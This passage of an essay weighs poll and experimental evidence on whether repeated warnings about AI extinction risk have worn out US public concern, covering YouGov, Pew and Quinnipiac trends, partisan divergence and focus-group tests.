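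The public already makes some of these distinctions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. For guidance on AI safety, respondents most trusted university researchers and international bodies, followed by researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. Those who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. The institute organized the 2023 pause letter, so it has a stake in how people see AI, but these results don't obviously favor it.

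### Has the public stopped listening?

If repeated warnings had worn out the public, concern should have fallen as the years passed without a catastrophe. The best test is a question that stays the same. YouGov (2023) asked Americans in April of that year how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and YouGov (2023) asked again in November. MarketingProfs reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives the one for the following June:

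| Survey | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The ten-point fall by late 2024 is too large to be sampling error and fits Roose's remark, which dates from about the same time. But the first survey came days after the pause letter, when AI was getting heavy news coverage, so concern may have just returned to a normal level. Concern was still only 37% in March 2025 but then rose six points in three months, so if the fall was due to fatigue, the fatigue didn't last.

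YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest survey, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same years without a catastrophe, so unfulfilled warnings alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. The two groups may have started with different levels of trust in the warners, which can be enough to make beliefs diverge. They also heard different things from politicians they trust. According to SmarterArticles, President Trump dismissed the extinction fears in September 2026 and later called them a hoax.

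Broader measures show no general loss of concern either. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, then changed little through June 2026, when it was again 52%. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that young adults' concern has kept rising. A Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Amodei's warning about office jobs came between those two surveys, as did much other news that could have affected the answers.

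Some evidence points the other way. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that the share of voters who say they are afraid of AI or find it dangerous fell from 16% in 2023 to 10%, while the share who are cautious or distrustful rose from 8% to 12%. YouGov found that the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Familiarity could explain both changes just as well as fatigue, since more people had used AI products by then.

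People can distrust AI companies and still worry about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% held both views. The poll doesn't show whether past warnings had damaged that trust, because a single survey can't separate their effect from that of everything else people dislike about technology companies.

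Experiments so far have tested the effect of one round of warnings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a March event at Harvard on a book that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the results can't show how the public would react. The experts' response isn't evidence of fatigue, since they had probably heard the arguments before. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a group that reads articles about large-scale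 AI risks, but it also measures the effect of only one reading session.

Focus groups suggest that describing a real incident can convince people of AI's dangers more effectively than naming the people who warn about them. For Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions as they listened to arguments for AI regulation. In July, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced those names with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and people found the danger much more plausible. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, and the groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A better experiment would show a randomly chosen group a list of earlier AI warnings and their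 outcomes, then give everyone the same new warning and compare the responses.

People's behavior is the clearest sign of their indifference. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people joined a February 2026 march in London, which the organizers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

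This looks like a cry-wolf effect, but it would also make sense for people who had never heard a false alarm. A household can protect itself by going down to the basement when a siren sounds, while one more marcher will hardly change what AI companies do, however real the danger is. Supporting collective precautions is more comparable to taking shelter, and many people still do. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.
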